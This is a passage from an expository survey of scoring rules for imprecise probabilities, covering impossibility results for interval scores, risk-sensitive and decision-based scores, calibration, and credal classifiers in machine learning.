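Scores also provide an argument for having probabilities at all. Suppose someone reports 0.6 for $A$ and 0.7 for not-$A$. Their total penalty is 0.65 if $A$ happens and 0.45 if it does not. Reporting 0.45 and 0.55 instead would reduce both penalties, to 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts can be beaten in this way, whatever happens, exactly when it violates the laws of probability. Joyce and other philosophers treat the penalty as a distance from the truth instead of a sum of money, and conclude that anyone who wants accurate beliefs should have probabilities. Joyce also defends credal sets, so he needs a measure of accuracy that works for them.

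### Why intervals are hard to score

Seidenfeld and colleagues first try scoring an interval from $p$ to $q$ by whichever end is closer to the truth. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it does not. But the vacuous interval then has a penalty of 0 every time. The obvious remedy is to charge for width by adding $\lambda(q-p)$. For the forecasts below, the penalty is the same whether or not the event happens:

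| Forecast | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

Forecasters can therefore tell in advance which of these reports has the lowest penalty, whatever they believe. With $\lambda=0.25$ it is the middle report, even for someone whose honest interval is 0 to 1. Changing $\lambda$ only changes which report everyone prefers.

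Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no score for intervals is strictly proper if it gives a single real number for each outcome and varies continuously with the report. Under every such score, some forecasters have no reason to report their honest interval instead of another. The proof assumes that a forecaster may always choose one report over another if the first report's penalty is no higher in any outcome.

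Schoenfield (2017) gives a short proof of a related result in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*. Suppose an interval forecast for heads has a penalty of 0.09 if the coin lands heads. As precise forecasts rise from 0 to 1, their penalty for heads falls continuously from 1 to 0, so one of them must have a penalty of 0.09. Under the Brier score it is 0.7, whose penalty for tails is 0.49. If the interval's penalty for tails were lower than this, nobody should forecast 0.7, and if it were higher, nobody should report the interval. A defender of credal sets wants to allow both forecasts, so the two penalties for tails must be equal.

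For every interval forecast, there is therefore a precise forecast that is equally accurate whatever happens. This result assumes that accuracy is a number between the scores of the best and worst precise forecasts, and that it varies continuously as a precise forecast changes. It also assumes that no probability or set of probabilities is less accurate than another belief state in one outcome and no more accurate in any. Under these assumptions, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the interval to the equally accurate precise forecast.

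Joyce responds that the accuracy of an indeterminate belief may also be indeterminate. One could give an interval from 1/3 to 2/3 a set of Brier penalties from 1/9 to 4/9, one for each probability it contains. Schoenfield's second argument applies even to these scores. An interval centred on 1/2 and a forecast of exactly 1/2 both treat heads and tails alike, so each should be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. If the interval were more accurate than the forecast when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails, so nobody should ever forecast 1/2.

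The same reasoning shows that 1/2 is never more accurate than the interval. So accuracy cannot explain why someone who knows that a coin is fair must use 1/2 rather than an interval around it. Schoenfield concludes that people who base all rational requirements on accuracy should not even permit these intervals. Someone who rejects imprecise beliefs can avoid the difficulty, because they can accept a score under which 1/2 always beats the interval.

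### Which assumption to give up

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, set out six assumptions that cannot all be true:

- Belief states can be sets of probabilities.
- Inaccuracy is a nonnegative number.
- It depends only on the belief state and the truth.
- Similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
- If one belief state is rational from a person's point of view, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
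- A rational person regards only their own belief state as rational.

Giving up continuity does not help much, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reject the last assumption and require only that rational people count their own beliefs among the rational ones. If Jules gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Jim gives it 0.901, neither has to think the other irrational.

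Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's weaker assumption allows scores for intervals, but these scores are not informative because, given some mild further conditions, each reduces to scoring one precise probability inside the interval. If that probability is the midpoint, for example, the vacuous interval [0, 1] always ties with a forecast of exactly 1/2. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because they think the case for imprecision rests on the quality of evidence rather than accuracy. A historian may know that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because they think every nineteenth-century president did. Both are right, but the historian has much better evidence.

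This is a good reply for anyone who thinks a belief state should reflect the weight of the evidence, but Joyce cannot use it because he holds that rules of evidence matter only as a means to accuracy. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that standard accuracy-based approaches let people switch between precise and imprecise beliefs without new evidence. On their alternative, an arbitrary switch from precise to imprecise is always irrational, but the reverse can be rational. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with only some decision rules, recommend imprecision.

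These theorems concern whether a score can give people a reason to hold or report an interval, and none of them shows that people who use intervals make worse forecasts.

### Scores that depend on attitudes to risk

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, builds scores from mistakes about gambles. One kind of mistake is to accept a gamble that loses, and another is to fail to accept one that would have won. To apply this to a single event, suppose bets on it are available at every price from 0 to 1, and a unit lost counts $k$ times as much as a unit of missed gain. For someone who buys below $p$ and sells above $q$, the total penalty is

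$$\tfrac12\big[(1-p)^2+k(1-q)^2\big]\ \text{if the event happens},\qquad \tfrac12\big[q^2+k\,p^2\big]\ \text{if it does not}.$$

With $k=1$, a precise forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, and the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 has a penalty of 0.3125. With $k=3$, these penalties rise to 0.5 and 0.375, respectively. The vacuous interval has a penalty of 0.5 in both cases.

A score can therefore favour an interval over a precise forecast. But with $k=3$, someone certain that a coin is fair would also minimise their expected penalty by reporting 0.25 to 0.75. The interval's width comes from dislike of losses, not from a lack of evidence. Konek aims to find, for every coherent belief state, some score under which nothing else is sure to do better. That would answer the charge that imprecise beliefs are always inferior, but people with different belief states might need different scores.

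In Singh, Chau and Muandet's *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the user of a forecast tells the forecaster how they will turn a credal set into a decision, then pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. If the user announces a fixed rule, such as taking the midpoint, the forecaster has no reason to report more than the midpoint. So the user announces a range of possible rules and picks one at random after receiving the forecast.

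Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the user will act on $0.4(1-w)+0.8w$ for a random weight $w$. This is 0.5 if $w$ is 0.25, and 0.7 if $w$ is 0.75. Reporting the full interval is best for every $w$, while reporting a precise 0.6 is best only when $w$ is 0.5. Singh and colleagues prove that a score of this type is strictly proper if every weight is possible and each distribution has its own best action. Such a score avoids the impossibility theorem, but it requires forecasters to evaluate their own scores by the user's rule. A forecaster who is more cautious than the user may still have a reason to misreport.

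Other methods drop the requirement of a single score for the whole interval. Seidenfeld and colleagues use two scores, one for each end. The score for the lower end $x$ is $(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $1+x^2$ if it does not. The extra 1 makes the lowest probability the worst case, so a maximin forecaster reports their true lower probability. A similar score works for the upper end. The forecaster has to treat one score as more important and use the other only to break ties, because adding the two would again reward false reports. For example, a vacuous forecaster would get a total penalty of 2 for the honest report but only 1.5 for a false report of exactly 0.5.

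Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary Brier score and ask which single numbers a person would be willing to report. Suppose a coin comes from a factory whose coins land heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. Someone who uses E-admissibility would be willing to report exactly those two numbers. Under maximality they would accept any number from 1/4 to 3/4, and under maximin only 1/2. E-admissibility therefore recovers the original set, including the gap between the two values, which can't be inferred from buying and selling prices. However, the score applies only to the number a person reports, so it gives them no direct incentive to list the others.

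### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. An interval forecast is calibrated, in a simple sense, if the frequency of the events falls inside the interval. The vacuous interval, from 0 to 1, always passes this test, so calibration needs to be combined with some reward for informative forecasts.

Good scores and good calibration go together for precise forecasts, but according to Singh and colleagues, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson found in 2024 that the two can diverge for imprecise ones. For example, suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, and it rains on 30% of such days. The interval is calibrated because it contains 0.3, but the single probability with the best worst-case Brier score is 0.5, which is not calibrated.

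Machine learning programs often choose the forecast that minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. Bailie and Derr (2025), in *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, study which features of a credal set this method can reveal. For one event and the Brier score, the chosen forecast is 0.5 if the event's probability interval contains 0.5, and otherwise the endpoint closest to 0.5, so it reveals very little about the interval.

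Intervals are common in public forecasting. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths during the pandemic. Its penalty for a range from $l$ to $u$ was the width of the range plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance by which the true figure fell outside it. With $\alpha=0.2$, a forecast of 100 to 150 admissions would receive a penalty of 50 if the true figure was 140 and 150 if it was 160. From November 2021, the project built its combined forecast from the ten models that had scored best over the previous 12 weeks.

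Konek uses the project as an example of scoring imprecise forecasts, because its assessors treated the ranges as lower and upper expectations. But under this score, a forecaster with a single precise distribution also does best to report a range, which for $\alpha=0.2$ leaves a 10% chance above it and a 10% chance below it. The project's record is therefore no evidence for or against credal sets.

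### Classifiers that return several labels

A classifier assigns a label to each case, such as a diagnosis to a patient. Naive Bayes estimates how common each label is and how often each feature occurs with it. It then combines these estimates as if the features were independent given the label. In the early 2000s, Marco Zaffalon replaced the estimates with intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model. The resulting naive credal classifier uses maximality to decide which labels to return.

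Discounted accuracy gives $1/m$ to an answer with $m$ labels if one of them is right, and 0 otherwise. A person who picked one of the $m$ labels at random would have the same average score. Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá argued in 2012 that this undervalues an honest "one of these two", because a random guess is a gamble and many people would prefer a certain half point. They proposed more generous versions, named after the score for a correct pair:

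| Labels returned, including the right one | Discounted accuracy | $u_{65}$ | $u_{80}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The choice of score can determine which model ranks higher. On the doubtful letters in the Dante experiment, the precise model was right 65% of the time. The imprecise model always returned at least two letters, so its discounted accuracy could not have been more than 47%.

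An early comparison, by Corani and Zaffalon in 2008, favoured the credal approach. They tested a version of the naive credal classifier designed for small or incomplete data sets. Naive Bayes was considerably less accurate on the cases where the credal classifier returned several labels than on the rest, where the two performed equally well. The credal classifier had therefore identified the cases that were hard for naive Bayes but, as in the Dante experiment, the probabilities from naive Bayes itself might have identified many of the same cases.

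### Sets of distributions or permission to abstain?

A precise classifier can return two labels when its most probable label is too uncertain. Under $u_{65}$, a pair that contains the true label scores 0.65, so with two possible labels the classifier should return both if the likelier one has a probability below 0.65. The table compares this rule, using a uniform prior, with a credal classifier that uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with $s=2$.

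| Earlier cases with the commoner label | Precise probability | Credal interval | Precise answer | Credal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1 | One label | Both labels |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.599 to 0.601 | Both labels | One label |

The precise classifier abstains when the labels are nearly balanced, and the credal classifier abstains when there are few data. In the second row, the credal classifier has enough data to return only the more common label, but that label will be wrong about 40% of the time. It would score about 0.60 on average under $u_{65}$, while returning both labels would score 0.65. In the first row, the better answer depends on whether the uniform prior was a good guess.

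A credal classifier can also take the score into account. If it chooses the answer with the highest lower expected score, it returns both labels in both rows. It differs from the precise classifier in this way only when data are scarce. A fair test would therefore let both classifiers abstain, use the same score for both, and examine cases with few data separately.

Some recent work on neural networks offers a partial solution. In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) train a network on labels that people disagree about. If 7 of 10 people call a picture a cat, the credal set contains every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. The network produces two predictions. Training fits one to the distribution in the set that maximizes its loss, and the other to the distribution that minimizes its loss. The network's forecast is the average of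 the two predictions, and the distance between them measures its uncertainty.

Wang and Chau report that the classifier compares favourably with competing methods in its balance of accuracy, calibration, and performance when it can set aside uncertain cases. They tested it on human disagreement, other networks' predictions, and artificially softened labels. The comparison is closer to a fair test because precise models can set cases aside too.

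It is still unclear how much the sets contribute. If the network could fit the cat picture perfectly, its two predictions would give "cat" 0.7 and 1. The distance between them would be 0.3, but a precise model trained on the votes would also give "cat" 0.7 and leave 0.3 for everything else. The credal set even discards some information, since it would allow the remaining 0.3 to go to "aeroplane" even if the other three people all said "dog". The set could also exclude the truth, because a picture that 60% of all people would call a cat can easily get 7 votes out of 10. Wang and Chau's theoretical guarantee assumes that the set contains the truth.

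*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) tests a network that predicts a belief function, which can assign probability to groups of labels. Ten labels form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection, such as 20. Manchingal compares it on standard collections of small images with Bayesian neural networks, which average over many possible settings of one network, and with ensembles of separately trained networks. Manchingal reports that the new network is more robust and better at detecting images unlike those it was trained on.

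To compare the models by a single number, Manchingal converts their predictions into credal sets and scores each set by its distance from the truth plus a weighted penalty for imprecision. The user chooses the weight, as with $\lambda$ for intervals, and a different weight can change which model scores best. The comparison is also between different ways of producing a set, since an ensemble already contains several distributions and becomes precise only when someone averages them.
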